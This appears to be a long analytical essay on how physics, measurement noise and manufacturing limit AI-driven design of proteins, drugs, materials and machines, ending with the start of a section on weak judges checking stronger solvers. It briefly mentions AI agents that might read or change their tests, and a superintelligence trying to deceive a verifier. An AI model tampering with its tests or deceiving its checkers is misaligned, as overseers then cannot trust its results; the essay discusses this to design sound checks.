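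## Where does physics limit the design of molecules and materials?

Living cells build proteins from 20 kinds of amino acid, so there are 20¹⁰⁰, or about 10¹³⁰, possible proteins that are 100 amino acids long. Nobody could ever list them all, because the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Each extra amino acid multiplies the number of possible proteins by 20.

A 256-bit cipher has about 10⁷⁷ keys, far fewer than the number of possible proteins 100 amino acids long, yet finding a useful protein is much easier than finding a key. A key with one wrong bit turns a message into gibberish that gives no hint of how close the key was, whereas a protein with one wrong amino acid often still works, only less well. Each protein of this length has 1,900 variants that differ from it in one position, so a laboratory can test them all, keep the best and repeat. Frances Arnold shared the 2018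 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for developing this kind of search, called directed evolution.

The supply of designs is effectively endless, but physics limits how well the best of them can perform.

### Caps on enzymes, drugs and solar cells

An enzyme is a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. It has to meet the molecule it acts on, its substrate, before it can do anything. Suppose the two meet at rate k₁ and then either drift apart unchanged at rate k₋₁ or react at rate k₂. When substrate is scarce, the enzyme's efficiency, which biochemists write as k_cat/K_M, is

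k_cat/K_M = k₁ × k₂ / (k₋₁ + k₂)

The fraction k₂ / (k₋₁ + k₂) is the chance that a meeting ends in a reaction. It can't exceed 1, so the efficiency can't exceed k₁, which depends on diffusion, the random motion of molecules in water. For two round molecules, k₁ is 4πDR, where D measures how fast they diffuse relative to each other and R is the distance between their centres when they touch. Typical values of 10⁻⁹ square metres per second for D and 10⁻⁹ metres for R give about 8 × 10⁹ per molar per second. Most of an enzyme's surface is inactive, so the real limit is often lower. *Theoretical Improvements in Enzyme Efficiency Associated with Noisy Rate Constants* puts the limit between 10⁸ and 10¹⁰.

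Triose phosphate isomerase, which helps cells break down sugar, works almost at this limit, but most enzymes are far slower. *Conserved interfaces mediate multiple protein–protein interactions in a prokaryotic metabolon* models the speeds of natural enzymes as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, centred on 10⁵ with a standard deviation of a factor of ten. A typical enzyme is then a thousand times slower than 10⁸, and only about one in 740 reaches it. *Synthetic biology for the directed evolution of protein biocatalysts* suggests that faster ones did not evolve because organisms didn't need them. Designers may therefore be able to make enzymes much faster than most natural ones.

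The second cap concerns drugs, many of which work by sticking to a protein and blocking it. Chemists measure the strength of binding by the dissociation constant K_d, the concentration of drug at which half the protein's binding sites are full. A lower K_d means tighter binding, and the energy of binding is

ΔG = RT ln K_d

where R is the gas constant and T the temperature. Near room temperature, every extra 1.4 kilocalories per mole (kcal/mol) makes K_d ten times smaller. Kuntz and colleagues (1999) surveyed the strongest binders then known. Among the smallest molecules, each additional non-hydrogen atom added about 1.5 kcal/mol, which tightens binding about 12-fold. Beyond 15 atoms the best binders hardly improved. They levelled off near 15 kcal/mol, a K_d of about 12 picomolar (trillionths of a mole per litre).

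The plateau probably isn't a law of physics. Kuntz and colleagues attribute it largely to "nonthermodynamic factors", and one plausible factor is that hardly anyone needs tighter binding. At 12 picomolar, a drug that attaches at a typical rate of 10⁶ per molar per second has a half-life on its target of about 16 hours, so a daily pill would gain little from staying bound a hundred times longer. Biotin, a vitamin with 16 non-hydrogen atoms, binds the egg-white protein avidin more than 10,000 times as tightly as the plateau, yet stays under 1.5 kcal/mol per atom.

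Kenny (2019), in *The nature of ligand efficiency*, adds that the survey pooled many different proteins. If the best known molecule binds weakly to a chemist's target protein, it doesn't help her much to know that another molecule of the same size binds a million times more tightly to a different protein. Her target may have no pocket where a small molecule can bind tightly.

The third cap is much firmer. In a solar cell, light lifts electrons across an energy gap that is a fixed property of the material. Photons with less energy than the gap pass straight through, and photons with more lose the excess as heat. If N is the number of photons per second with energy above the gap E_g, and P is the total power of the sunlight, the efficiency η obeys

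η ≤ E_g × N / P

In a solar cell, a narrow band gap catches more photons but gets less energy from each, so a gap in between is best. In 1961, William Shockley and Hans-Joachim Queisser calculated that this tradeoff limits efficiency to about 44%. A cell must also lose some energy by emitting light, which lowered their limit to 30%. Later calculations used measured sunlight and added a mirror behind the cell, which raised the limit to 33.16%.

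By 2024 the best crystalline silicon cells converted 27.1% of the sunlight that hit them into electricity. Cells made from perovskites, a family of crystals that are cheap to make, went from 3.8% in 2009 to 27% in 2025. No designer, however intelligent, could get more than about a fifth more power from cells like these, which have a single light-absorbing junction. Cells with more junctions can exceed that limit. Engineers have reached 34.85% by stacking a perovskite layer on silicon, so that each layer absorbs a different part of the spectrum. A cell with four junctions under concentrated light has reached 47.6%, and the limit for infinitely many junctions is 86.8%.

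### Proteins made to order

A protein's sequence largely determines the shape it folds into, so predicting the shape involves little irreducible noise. The difficulty was computational, and biologists worked on the problem for half a century. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 won the field's blind prediction contest with a median error of about one ångström, less than the width of an atom, compared with almost three for the next-best entry. By 2022 DeepMind had published predicted structures for over 200 million proteins. Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry with David Baker, who pioneered work on the reverse problem, finding a sequence that folds into a desired shape.

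Researchers judge designs by their hit rate, the share that bind the target in the laboratory. Antibodies, the immune system's proteins for recognising invaders, were especially hard to design from scratch. Earlier methods had hit rates below 0.1%, according to Pharma Focus Europe's *Chai Discovery Unveils Chai-2 Breakthrough* (2025). *Zero-shot antibody design in a 24-well plate* reports that Chai Discovery's model Chai-2 reached 16% with about 20 designs for each of 52 targets.

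Almost half the targets yielded at least one hit, but if every design had an independent 16% chance of success, 20 designs would produce a hit 97% of the time. The hits must therefore have been concentrated on the easier targets. *Revisiting Structure-Based Filtering for AI-Designed Antibodies* (2026) also describes current hit rates as limited and strongly dependent on the target.

Results from autumn 2026 vary just as much:

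- *TorchCraft* (2026) describes a system that found small protein binders for all four protein targets it tried. Representative binders had a K_d between 2 and 60 nanomolar (billionths of a mole per litre).
- In *Designing Protein Structures from Natural Language* (2026), an AI agent described the shapes it wanted in words, and a second model turned the descriptions into proteins. The target was GM2A, a protein involved in a rare inherited disease, for which an earlier campaign of 30 designs had found nothing. Six of the 89 proteins tested bound reasonably well, the best at 107 nanomolar.
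- *Aptamers as a sandbox for lab-in-the-loop agentic molecular discovery* (2026) concerns aptamers, short strands of DNA or RNA that bind a target. AI agents proposed about a thousand candidates per round and saw the laboratory results before starting the next. Against the muscle protein myoglobin, their hit rate was 10.2% in the first round, 3.7% in the second and 33.5% in the third.

Even the tightest of these protein binders is about 170 times weaker than the plateau that Kuntz and colleagues found, and proteins can bind a target over a much larger area than small molecules can. So binding strength can still increase, though many uses don't require tighter binding.

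Designed enzymes are further from the diffusion limit. In 2025 Baker's group used AI to design serine hydrolases, enzymes that use water to cut certain chemical bonds, and the best had an efficiency of about 2 × 10⁵. That is typical of a natural enzyme but only about 1/500 of the lower end of the diffusion limit. The group had also chosen a substrate that is unusually easy to cut.

### Were the new materials new?

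In November 2023 Google DeepMind announced that its system GNoME had predicted 2.2 million new crystal structures, of which about 380,000 looked stable. At the same time, a team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory guided by AI, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days.

Robert Palgrave of University College London, Leslie Schoop of Princeton and colleagues reviewed the A-Lab's evidence and concluded that it had made no new materials. They found errors in the software's analysis of many of the X-ray patterns used to identify crystals. They argued that about two thirds of the claimed successes were probably known compounds in which the atoms are disordered. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab work, replied that the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do, and conceded that a person could analyse the patterns better.

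The disorder matters because the predictions assume a temperature of absolute zero. Suppose a predicted crystal has two metals that alternate regularly. If their atoms can swap places at random, disorder lowers the free energy by up to kT ln 2 per site, the same quantity as in Landauer's limit. In a furnace at 1,000 kelvin, that is 0.06 electronvolts. Unless the ordered arrangement is more stable by at least that much, the atoms will tend to mix, and the result may be a material chemists already have. The X-ray patterns of the ordered and disordered versions often differ by only a few faint peaks.

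Anthony Cheetham and Ram Seshadri of the University of California, Santa Barbara, raised a different objection to GNoME's list. They examined a sample in 2024 and found little evidence of compounds that were all of new, credible and useful. Many were slight variations on known crystals, and others contained radioactive elements too rare for practical use.

Newer systems start from the property someone wants. Microsoft's MatterGen, published in January 2025, generated a crystal that was supposed to have a stiffness (bulk modulus) of 200 gigapascals. Chemists made it and measured 169, so the prediction was fairly good. But the claim of novelty failed again when the chemist Mikkel Juelsholt pointed out that the material matched one first reported in 1972, which was in the model's training data.

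In September 2025, researchers led by Mingda Li at MIT reported a clearer success. Their method, SCIGEN, forces a generative model to use particular geometric patterns that can produce unusual magnetic behaviour. The model generated over ten million candidates, of which about a million passed a stability check. The team simulated 26,000 of those in detail, and their collaborators made two previously unknown compounds.

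The figure of two out of ten million reflects the limits of chemistry laboratories more than the quality of the candidates. Biologists can make almost any protein the same way, by ordering the DNA and putting it into cells. A crystal usually needs its own recipe, with the right ingredients, temperatures and timing, and predictions of stability don't provide one. This is a good reason to expect AI's lead to grow more slowly in materials than in proteins.

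### Where the noise comes in

Measurements vary even for simple binding. In 2012 Christian Kramer and colleagues compared published values for how strongly the same molecule binds to the same protein, and found a standard deviation equivalent to a factor of about 3.5. Experiments can also produce false hits. In the aptamer work, some apparent hits were sticking to the beads that held the protein in place, and the hit rate fell in the second round as the researchers screened these out.

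Even good simulations of binding energy are typically off by about 1 kcal/mol, which changes K_d by a factor of five. At Abbott Laboratories, about 80% of more than 50,000 small changes to molecules shifted the binding energy by less than 1.4 kcal/mol. If the shifts follow a bell curve, a simulation with an error of 1 kcal/mol would explain only about half the variation in these shifts. It would still help a chemist choose which molecule to make next, but she would have to make the molecule to find out how strongly it binds.

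Hit rates that come only from a computer are especially suspect. In *Agent-guided epitope excision enables economical de novo binder design* (2026), a human expert working with an AI agent reached a computed hit rate of 9.3%, compared with 5.1% for the expert alone, and used just over half as much computing. A variant of the same campaign appeared to reach 32.6% by one score but 19.3% by another. The aptamer researchers checked 12 computational measures against their third-round results, and most of the measures did little better than chance.

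False alarms are an especially serious problem because good designs are rare. Suppose 1 design in 100 binds, and a computer filter keeps 80% of the designs that bind and 10% of those that don't. Only about 7% of the designs sent to the laboratory will bind. Halving the false alarms would nearly double that share, so better filters would help a great deal even if the designs never improved.

Errors in measurement and simulation can mostly be reduced by averaging repeated measurements and using more computing power to run better simulations. It is much harder to predict what a molecule will do in a living body.

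### What happens in patients

Phase 1 of a drug trial gives the drug to a small group, mainly to test its safety and how the body handles it. Phase 2 tests whether it helps people with the disease, and Phase 3 checks the result in a much larger group. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* points out that Phase 1 therefore mostly tests the molecule, while Phase 2 tests the biological theory behind it.

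The best-known evidence on AI drugs is a 2024 analysis by Jayatunga and colleagues. By the end of 2023, 21 of 24 AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1, according to *Redefining drug discovery*. Heffernan, in *AI is finding drugs faster*, cites a larger count from the journal *Cancer Treatment Reviews*, which covers 129 AI-enabled drugs up to March 2026, and compares it with industry-wide figures. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, describes the results of a third comparison, by the health data company IQVIA, which covers only small companies.

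| Drugs | Passed Phase 1 | Passed Phase 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AI-discovered, to end of 2023 (Jayatunga and colleagues) | 88% | About 40% |
| AI-enabled, to March 2026 (*Cancer Treatment Reviews*) | 77.8% | 19.5% |
| AI-enabled, small companies, latest three years (IQVIA) | 75% | Same as similar companies |
| Whole industry | 52% | 29% |

The Phase 1 advantage is probably real, but its size is uncertain. With only 24 molecules, the true rate behind the 88% could be between about 69% and 96%. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says that around 70% of all drugs move on from Phase 1, which would make AI's lead much smaller. *A Risk-Tiered Validation Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery* adds that companies apply the label "AI-discovered" loosely and supply much of the data themselves. Critics cited in *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* say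 that AI companies have also tended to choose well-understood targets, where safety problems are less likely.

On the *Cancer Treatment Reviews* figures, 15.2% of AI drugs would pass both phases, compared with 15.1% for the industry. In that case AI has only moved failures from Phase 1 to Phase 2, where they cost more. Roland rejects this interpretation because IQVIA found no drop in Phase 2, though none of the counts shows an advantage there either. Over half of the 129 drugs were for cancer, and cancer drugs fail unusually often, so the 19.5% may reflect the disease more than the design method.

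Individual drugs fit the same pattern. The most successful so far is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. Takeda reports that it met all its main goals in two large Phase 3 trials, and the FDA is due to decide whether to approve it in early 2027. In a separate trial, it completely cleared the skin of over 35% of patients, more than 2.5 times the rate for an approved rival, Sotyktu, according to BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial*. Both drugs block the protein TYK2. Zasocitinib's designers already knew that blocking TYK2 helps patients, and they made a better molecule for doing so.

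How much credit AI deserves is disputed because the designers combined machine learning with physics simulations, as AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* notes. Claims about approval are disputed for the same reason. According to the tracker, the FDA had approved no AI-discovered drug as of October 2026, but Heffernan reports that in September the agency approved lirafugratinib, a cancer drug from a platform that combines machine learning with laboratory work.

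Rentosertib is a harder test, because AI chose the target as well as the molecule. The drug is for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Its Phase 2a trial randomly assigned 71 patients to one of three doses or a placebo for 12 weeks, according to *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline*. Patients on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity, while those on the placebo lost 20. The result is encouraging, but with fewer than 20 people per group, a few unusual patients could account for much of it. A Phase 3 trial began recruiting in September 2026 and should produce its main results around October 2029.

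Other drugs have failed for familiar reasons. Recursion, an AI drug company, dropped REC-994 after patients' long-term results looked no different from the disease's natural course. Verge Genomics' candidate for the nerve disease ALS did not get past an early trial (Bilodeau, 2026, *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*).

AI may also learn to predict which trials will fail. In July 2026 the start-up BioinvestGPT gave Reuters its forecasts for several major trials, and it has since been right about five out of six, according to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*. Coin tosses would do at least that well 11% of the time, so this is only a promising start. The wrong forecast was for a heart drug that lowers a type of cholesterol particle as intended but didn't prevent heart attacks or strokes.

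### How much would a perfect designer gain?

Designing a molecule for a particular shape or binding strength is close to a mathematical problem, with little noise and, in some cases, a firm physical limit. A much stronger AI could pull far ahead of people here, until it neared that limit or binding was no longer the main obstacle. Synthesis is noisier because recipes fail for reasons that are hard to foresee, but chemists can see within days that a batch has failed and try again. Better tools could make harmful molecules easier to design as well as useful ones, but making them would still take materials and laboratory skill, so safeguards can also act at that stage.

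In a living body, most of the uncertainty comes from facts nobody has measured, such as which of a patient's many interacting proteins is driving the disease. This uncertainty can't be reduced with the information now available. New experiments can remove some of it, and a stronger reasoner may be much better at choosing them. A designer can also avoid some of it by favouring molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict, but this doesn't reduce the uncertainty about the patient.

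Regulators approve about 12% of the drug candidates that enter human trials. Across the industry, 52% of candidates pass Phase 1. If AI designed molecules so well that all of them passed Phase 1, and nothing else changed, the approval rate would rise to about 23%. Raising it much further would require better knowledge of disease.

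## Can technology be designed long before it can be built?

A drug designer can't know everything about a patient's body, but she can favour molecules whose behaviour is easy to predict. Engineers have much more freedom to choose predictable designs, so they can sometimes use known physics to show that a machine is possible decades before anyone can build it. K. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, calls this *exploratory engineering*. "Standard engineering delivers artifacts; exploratory engineering delivers knowledge," he writes, as quoted in Goodreads' *Radical Abundance Quotes*. An AI could produce this kind of knowledge without waiting for the means to build the machine.

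### Designing around uncertainty

Unlike a forecaster, who has to take the world as it is, a designer can choose parts she understands and add a safety margin. If the margin is large enough, her uncertainty matters little, even if she can't reduce it. Suppose the strength of a cable is uncertain by 10% and its load by 20% (one standard deviation each), and both errors follow a bell curve. If the cable's average strength equals the average load, it breaks half the time. A cable 1.5 times as strong breaks 2.3% of the time, and one twice as strong breaks about once in 5,000 times.

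A designer can also keep alternatives in reserve. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* repeats an example of Drexler's, a tiny device that needs a motor, a power supply, a vacuum pump, a pressure sensor and a gas-tight wall, with ten plausible designs for each. If every design has an independent 50% chance of working, a blueprint with only one design for each part has a 3% chance of working. But the chance that every part has at least one working design is (1 − 0.5¹⁰)⁵, or 99.5%. A fault in one pump design is therefore weak evidence that the device can't be built. The calculation fails if all ten pumps rely on the same mistaken assumption, or if the pump that works doesn't fit the motor that works.

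### Rockets and satellites

Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, worked out how to reach space in *Exploration of the Universe with Reaction Machines* (1903). When a rocket of mass m throws a small mass dm backwards at speed v_e, it gains speed v_e × dm/m. Adding up these gains until the fuel runs out gives the rocket equation:

Δv = v_e × ln(m₀/m₁)

Here m₀ is the rocket's mass at lift-off and m₁ its mass without fuel. A rocket needs a Δv of about 9.4 km/s to reach a low orbit, nearly 8 for the orbital speed and the rest to overcome gravity and air resistance on the way up. The mass ratio m₀/m₁ then depends only on how fast the exhaust leaves the rocket:

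| Exhaust speed | Mass ratio needed | Fuel per tonne reaching orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 km/s (optimistic for gunpowder) | 110 | 109 tonnes |
| 3.3 km/s (kerosene and oxygen) | 17 | 16 tonnes |
| 4.4 km/s (hydrogen and oxygen, real engines) | 8.5 | 7.5 tonnes |
| 5.7 km/s (hydrogen and oxygen, Tsiolkovsky's ideal) | 5.2 | 4.2 tonnes |

Fuel needs tanks and engines. If these weigh a tenth as much as the fuel, they take up 750 kilograms of every tonne that a hydrogen rocket brings to orbit, which leaves 250 kilograms for cargo. With an exhaust speed of 2 km/s, they would weigh 10.9 tonnes for every tonne meant to reach orbit, so the rocket can't work. Engineers later solved this problem by dropping empty tanks on the way up, and modern solid-fuel rockets reach orbit using several stages and much better fuel than gunpowder.

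Tsiolkovsky made mistakes. His exhaust speed of 5.7 km/s assumes that all the heat of burning turns into motion, which no real engine achieves. Accounting for the lost heat raises the necessary mass ratio from 5.2 to 8.5, which is harder to achieve but still possible. He also repeated a report that iron becomes dozens of times stronger at the temperature of liquid air. When a critic corrected him in the 1920s, he replied that the part in question would never get that cold. He could also use his method to rule out designs. A 300-metre cannon could in theory fire instruments 300 kilometres up, but he calculated that the acceleration would press them down with 1,001 times their normal weight.

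He warned that a full solution would take "a thousand times more work" than he had done. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* (2026) points out that the first rocket reached space 41 years later. A hydrogen-fuelled stage first flew successfully in 1963. Knowing that rockets could reach space did little by itself to get them there. Few people outside Russia read the paper, and the American Robert Goddard repeated much of the work 17 years later.

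Epoch AI's other example of success is Arthur C. Clarke's 1945 proposal for a worldwide network of communication satellites. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator takes exactly a day to circle the Earth, so it stays over the same spot. It has a line of sight to about 163° of longitude along the equator, and three such satellites cover almost the whole planet. One was relaying television by 1964. Clarke had expected people to live on board and maintain the equipment, but transistors made that unnecessary. Epoch AI admits that it picked these examples to make its point and that the record might look much worse with the failures included.

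### Molecular factories and interstellar probes

Drexler's own best-known proposal is still in dispute. Chemists normally let molecules bump into each other in a liquid, but Drexler wants machines that move reactive molecules into place so that they bond exactly where the designer intends. Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought such machines were impossible. The two men argued about it in letters published in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003).

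Smalley objected that controlling a reaction means controlling many atoms at once, and that the machine's fingers, themselves made of atoms, would be too fat to fit around them all and too sticky to let go. Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. The atoms in a molecule are already bonded together, so the machine only has to position the molecule, much as enzymes and ribosomes (the cell's protein builders) do.

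In that case, Smalley answered, the machine would need water, as enzymes do, and could never make silicon or steel. He overstated the need for water, since chemists had known since the 1980s that some enzymes work in organic solvents. Drexler said his factories would contain no enzymes and would use conveyors and positioning arms, with noise margins and spare parts to deal with errors. If a reaction gave the wrong product, the designer could change the conditions or choose to make something else. Smalley's last objection was that the list of reactions that work reliably this way might be "very, very short".

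The argument depends on how long that list is. Drexler could choose something else, as with the ten pumps, but Smalley was in effect saying that all the options share a fault. Smalley didn't prove this, but Drexler hadn't shown a long list of working reactions either.

Evidence has since emerged for parts of the idea. In 2003 Noriaki Oyabu and colleagues in Japan used the tip of a microscope to pull single silicon atoms out of a surface and put others back, though this is far from factory production. *Drexler's Nanotech Software* describes Drexler's diamond-like machines as not close to buildable, with no clear path even to the tools for building them. The tools for building with proteins and DNA mostly work, and in 2003 Drexler suggested that engineers start with such self-assembling molecules.

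The economist Robin Hanson, in *My Critique Of Drexler* on Overcoming Bias, thinks little in Drexler's technical book *Nanosystems* is likely to be very wrong. Drexler's dates seem less reliable. A commenter on *How and why to read Drexler on AI* recalls that in 1995 Drexler predicted complete assemblers by 2026. Calculating that physics allows a machine doesn't show how many problems must be solved before it can be built.

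Armstrong and Sandberg, in *Eternity in six hours*, go much further. They argue that humanity could probably launch probes to every reachable galaxy, using resources that would be modest for a civilisation that already spans many stars. They start from a 1980s design for a probe that lands, copies itself from local materials and sends the copies onwards, and add a plan for taking planets apart. Nobody has built a machine that copies itself from raw materials, although living cells show that it can be done. The fastest spacecraft so far, the Parker Solar Probe, reached 0.06% of the speed of light by falling towards the Sun. Tsiolkovsky could describe the fuel and basic working of the engine he lacked, whereas Armstrong and Sandberg lack the machine on which the rest of their plan depends, and having energy to spare would not make up for that.

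### How hard is each technology?

The forecaster Ajeya Cotra has argued that a year or two after superhuman AIs take over research, they would probably develop near-light-speed spacecraft or molecular nanotechnology. Epoch AI objects that people making such forecasts consider how good the AIs might be but neglect how hard each technology is to develop. It proposes choosing a technology and defining it concretely, stating what the AIs can do (how many there are, how fast they think, what robots they control), and then estimating how long they would take or what resources they would need.

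Nobody knows what a superintelligence could do, but a forecast can start by estimating what a billion AIs as good as the best human experts could do. If they could develop nanotechnology in a few years, a billion cleverer AIs could too. If they couldn't, the estimate shows which further abilities the forecast depends on.

The only public example Epoch AI knows of is Damon Binder's work on solar power. In *The AI industrial explosion part 4 cheap power*, Binder asks how fast a solar grid could reproduce itself if robots did all the work. Today's panels take about a year to produce the energy used to make them, because most of their material is there to help them survive decades outdoors. Binder designs panels to last one year. With batteries and 1,000 kilometres of transmission lines, his system would produce the energy used to make it in 10.4 days.

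If all that energy goes into building more of the same, the system could double about once a week. But factories take energy to build as well, and the faster the system grows, the less time each factory has had to earn that energy back. In Binder's estimate this adds 154g days to the payback time, where g is the growth rate per day. The fastest possible growth then satisfies

10.4g + 154g² = 1

which gives g ≈ 0.054, or a doubling every 13 days. Construction and processing delays raise this to 16 days, and across his four designs the answer stays between about ten days and a month.

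This limit applies only to energy. Robots and computer chips need much longer supply chains, and Binder finds them harder to reason about. He also assumes the use of perovskite tandem cells, which nobody yet makes at the necessary scale. Moorhouse (2026) interviewed Binder, and the person who shared the interview on a discussion forum commented that Binder's work shows that an industrial explosion is possible but gives little indication of how likely it is. Tsiolkovsky's paper also showed that something was possible but gave little indication of how likely it was.

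Some people prefer to argue from biology. *If Drexler Is Wrong, He May as Well Be Right* treats animals as stronger evidence that industry could copy itself quickly than anything in Drexler, with doubling times of one to three days. Epoch AI considers such analogies weak evidence. Algae can double in a couple of hours, as Binder notes, but they don't generate or transmit electricity.

*How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), which the research group Forethought calls a rough note, applies a similar approach to computing. Chips perform about 10¹³ operations per joule. If an operation erases about ten bits, Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, allows 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Efficiency could therefore improve three-million-fold, though only about 200-fold with current types of chip. Building more chips and powering them with sunlight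 that falls on Earth could increase total computing power by another factor of 300,000.

Forethought's figure for software is larger than either of these, and much less certain. A person learns everything she knows with about 10²⁴ operations, while Forethought expected a coming AI model to need 10²⁹, or 100,000 times as many. It multiplies that gap by between 10⁴ and 10¹⁰ to account for better data and better algorithms than the brain's, and settles on a total of about 10¹². The chip figure rests on physics, while the software figure rests mostly on judgment about how wasteful brains are, and neither comes with a design for achieving it.

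### Why projects overrun

Even when a design is sound, carrying it out is far less predictable than the physics. The Oxford researcher Bent Flyvbjerg has collected data on over 16,000 large projects. Only 8.5% met their original estimates of cost and time, and 0.5% also delivered the promised benefits, according to The Economist's *Why do big projects go wrong* (2023). The Channel Tunnel cost 80% more than planned and the Sydney Opera House 1,400% more. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (2014) finds no improvement in 70 years.

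Much of this error is systematic, and a less optimistic planner, human or AI, could remove that part. *Why do large projects go over budget?*, in strategy+business, gives an average overrun of 62%. If that figure is right, planners keep making the same mistake, and they would do better by adding 62% to their estimates.

The extreme cases are harder to plan for. In IT, 18% of projects went over budget by more than half, and those projects overran by 447% on average. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022) finds that the overruns follow a power law with a tail so fat that no true average exists, because larger overruns keep turning up as more projects are included. Safety margins work badly against this kind of risk. Making the cable twice as strong as its load, instead of 1.5 times, cut the risk of failure about a hundredfold, but doubling an IT project's reserve fund cuts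 the chance of running out by less than half.

Choosing a different kind of project helps more. Solar farms have the best record for avoiding overruns. In Inside Climate News' *What Lego—Yes, Lego—Can Teach Us About Avoiding Energy Project Boondoggles*, Flyvbjerg credits their modular design. If a farm has 1,000 identical units and the cost of each is independently uncertain by 50%, the total is uncertain by only 1.6%. Builders also learn from the first units how to install the rest, which helps because, Flyvbjerg says, people are bad at getting things right the first time and learn by trial and error.

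Engineers get fewer chances to learn with a jet engine or an opera house. If a machine has 100 places where parts interact, and each has a 99% chance of working as intended, the machine has only a 37% chance of working the first time. If it fails, the engineers have to test it to find out which interactions went wrong.

### What AI can do with hardware

AI is already strong at processor design when the tests are good. In *From Seed to BLOOM*, Cui, Hermida-Rivera and colleagues (2026) set AI agents to work on BOOM, an open-source processor core that researchers had developed for over a decade. In under a month, without human help, the agents made it 2.34 times faster. The new design completed 85% more instructions per clock cycle and ran at a 27% higher clock speed, but took up 33% more area. The researchers checked the final design on a benchmark of 30 trillion instructions. They had spent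 many months on the set-up, partly to keep the agents from reading or changing the tests.

The start-up Verkor reports that its agent turned a 219-word brief into the complete layout of a simple processor in 12 hours. *Design Conductor* (Krishna, Krishna and Chin, 2026) compares the processor's performance to that of a cheap Intel chip from 2011. Two months later, *Design Conductor 2.0* (2026) described an AI accelerator designed in 80 hours. None of these reports describes a manufactured chip. Verification often accounts for over half the cost of developing a chip, and a single manufacturing run can cost tens of millions of dollars, so a bug that the simulations miss is very expensive.

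Results are much worse for machines with moving parts, and for the software that engineers use to design them:

- Gao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *EngiWorld*, tested seven models on professional engineering tasks. The best scored 44.7 out of 100, and only 3.6% of runs succeeded when the task needed several programs.
- Ma, Li and Li (2026), in *CADWorld*, report 17.5% for the best AI agent on long mechanical design tasks, compared with 87% for experts.
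- Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Can It Actually Work?*, asked four models to design mechanisms such as clamps and alarm clocks that had to work in a physical simulation. Together they solved 34 of 46 tasks, but the strongest model solved only 5 of the 15 most complex.

Some of these failures come from clumsy use of programs made for people, since every model in EngiWorld did worse with a mouse than with typed commands. Newer models have also replaced the ones it tested. But Zhang and colleagues found that all four models did worst where parts touch, slide or lock together, which is a more basic weakness.

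Chips are easier to design because their designers removed most of this trouble decades ago. A logic gate treats any voltage near the right level as a 1 or 0, so small errors disappear at every step, and a simulator can predict exactly what a billion gates will do. Gears and latches have no such margin for error. Feedback also helps with designing mechanical parts, as better organised physical tests raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra from 8 tasks to 22.

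Someone also has to decide what to test. In *MechFoundry*, Luo, Conte and colleagues (2026) built an agent that analysed the strength of 50 objects for about $1.30 each. It had to guess how people use each object, where the loads fall and what each part is made of, and there was no equivalent of a software test suite to check those guesses. The researchers had other language models grade them, which is a weak substitute. *Agentic AI in Engineering and Manufacturing* (Edwards, Bauer and colleagues, 2026), based on over 30 interviews, reports that industry has so far found AI most useful for structured, repetitive work.

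### Where a lead could keep growing

Physics often limits how well a particular machine can perform. The chemical energy of hydrogen and oxygen limits how fast they can leave a rocket, so even a perfect engine would only lower the mass ratio for orbit from 8.5 towards 5.2. The choice of what to build has no such limit. Engineers at the aerospace company RTX calculated that the 70 or so components of a hydrogen jet engine could be arranged in about 10⁷⁵ ways, and their search program picked out 4,202 that looked feasible (Oxford, 2026, *AI search tool helps design next generation hydrogen jet engine*). A stronger AI could search more widely and combine ideas from more fields than any one engineer knows. Its lead over people could be open-ended wherever known physics and good simulators are enough to judge the result.

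Building a design is slower than creating it. RTX still had to test its concept on rigs. The Dubai company LEAP 71 used rule-based software to design a rocket engine that a metal printer made in 289 hours. However, 3D Printing Industry's *LEAP 71 and HBD produce 200 kN 3D printed aerospike rocket engine* reports test firings only of smaller engines. In 2026, MIT gave students four weeks to design, build and test a small jet engine with AI's help. One professor concluded that AI can greatly speed up such work, but that manufacturing "remained the fundamental rate-limiting step" (MIT News' *Can AI build a jet engine?* (2026)).

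Suppose an engine needs 20 rounds of testing, and each round takes two weeks to design and six to build and test, for a total of 160 weeks. An AI that designs instantly would cut this to 120 weeks. An AI that designs no faster than people but needs only five rounds would cut it to 40. AI's greatest contribution to hardware may therefore be to make most prototypes unnecessary, which would require simulations accurate enough to replace them. Engineers first have to build something and run it when parts rub, wear out or burn in ways that nobody has measured.

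## Can a weaker judge check a far stronger solver?

Engineers have to build an engine to test it, but some answers take very little work to check. Finding the factors of 8,051 by hand takes a while, yet anyone can confirm that 83 × 97 = 8,051. *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) notes that for the product of two 1,000-digit primes, checking the factors takes a split second, while finding them is practically impossible. The check works equally well whether the factors came from a sieve algorithm, a stolen key or a superintelligence that wants to deceive the person checking.

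Many claims don't come with a check like this. Suppose an AI says that a 3-SAT problem with 100 variables has exactly three million solutions. It can list them, and a computer can test each one, but the list doesn't show that there are no others. Nobody knows how to give short proofs of such claims in general, but a weak judge can still check them by asking the AI questions.

### Questioning a prover of unlimited power

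A colour-blind woman has two balls that look the same to her, and a friend claims that one is red and the other green. She holds them behind her back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them again and asks him whether she swapped them. He can always tell if the colours differ, but otherwise he can only guess, and he would guess correctly 20 times in a row about once in a million attempts.

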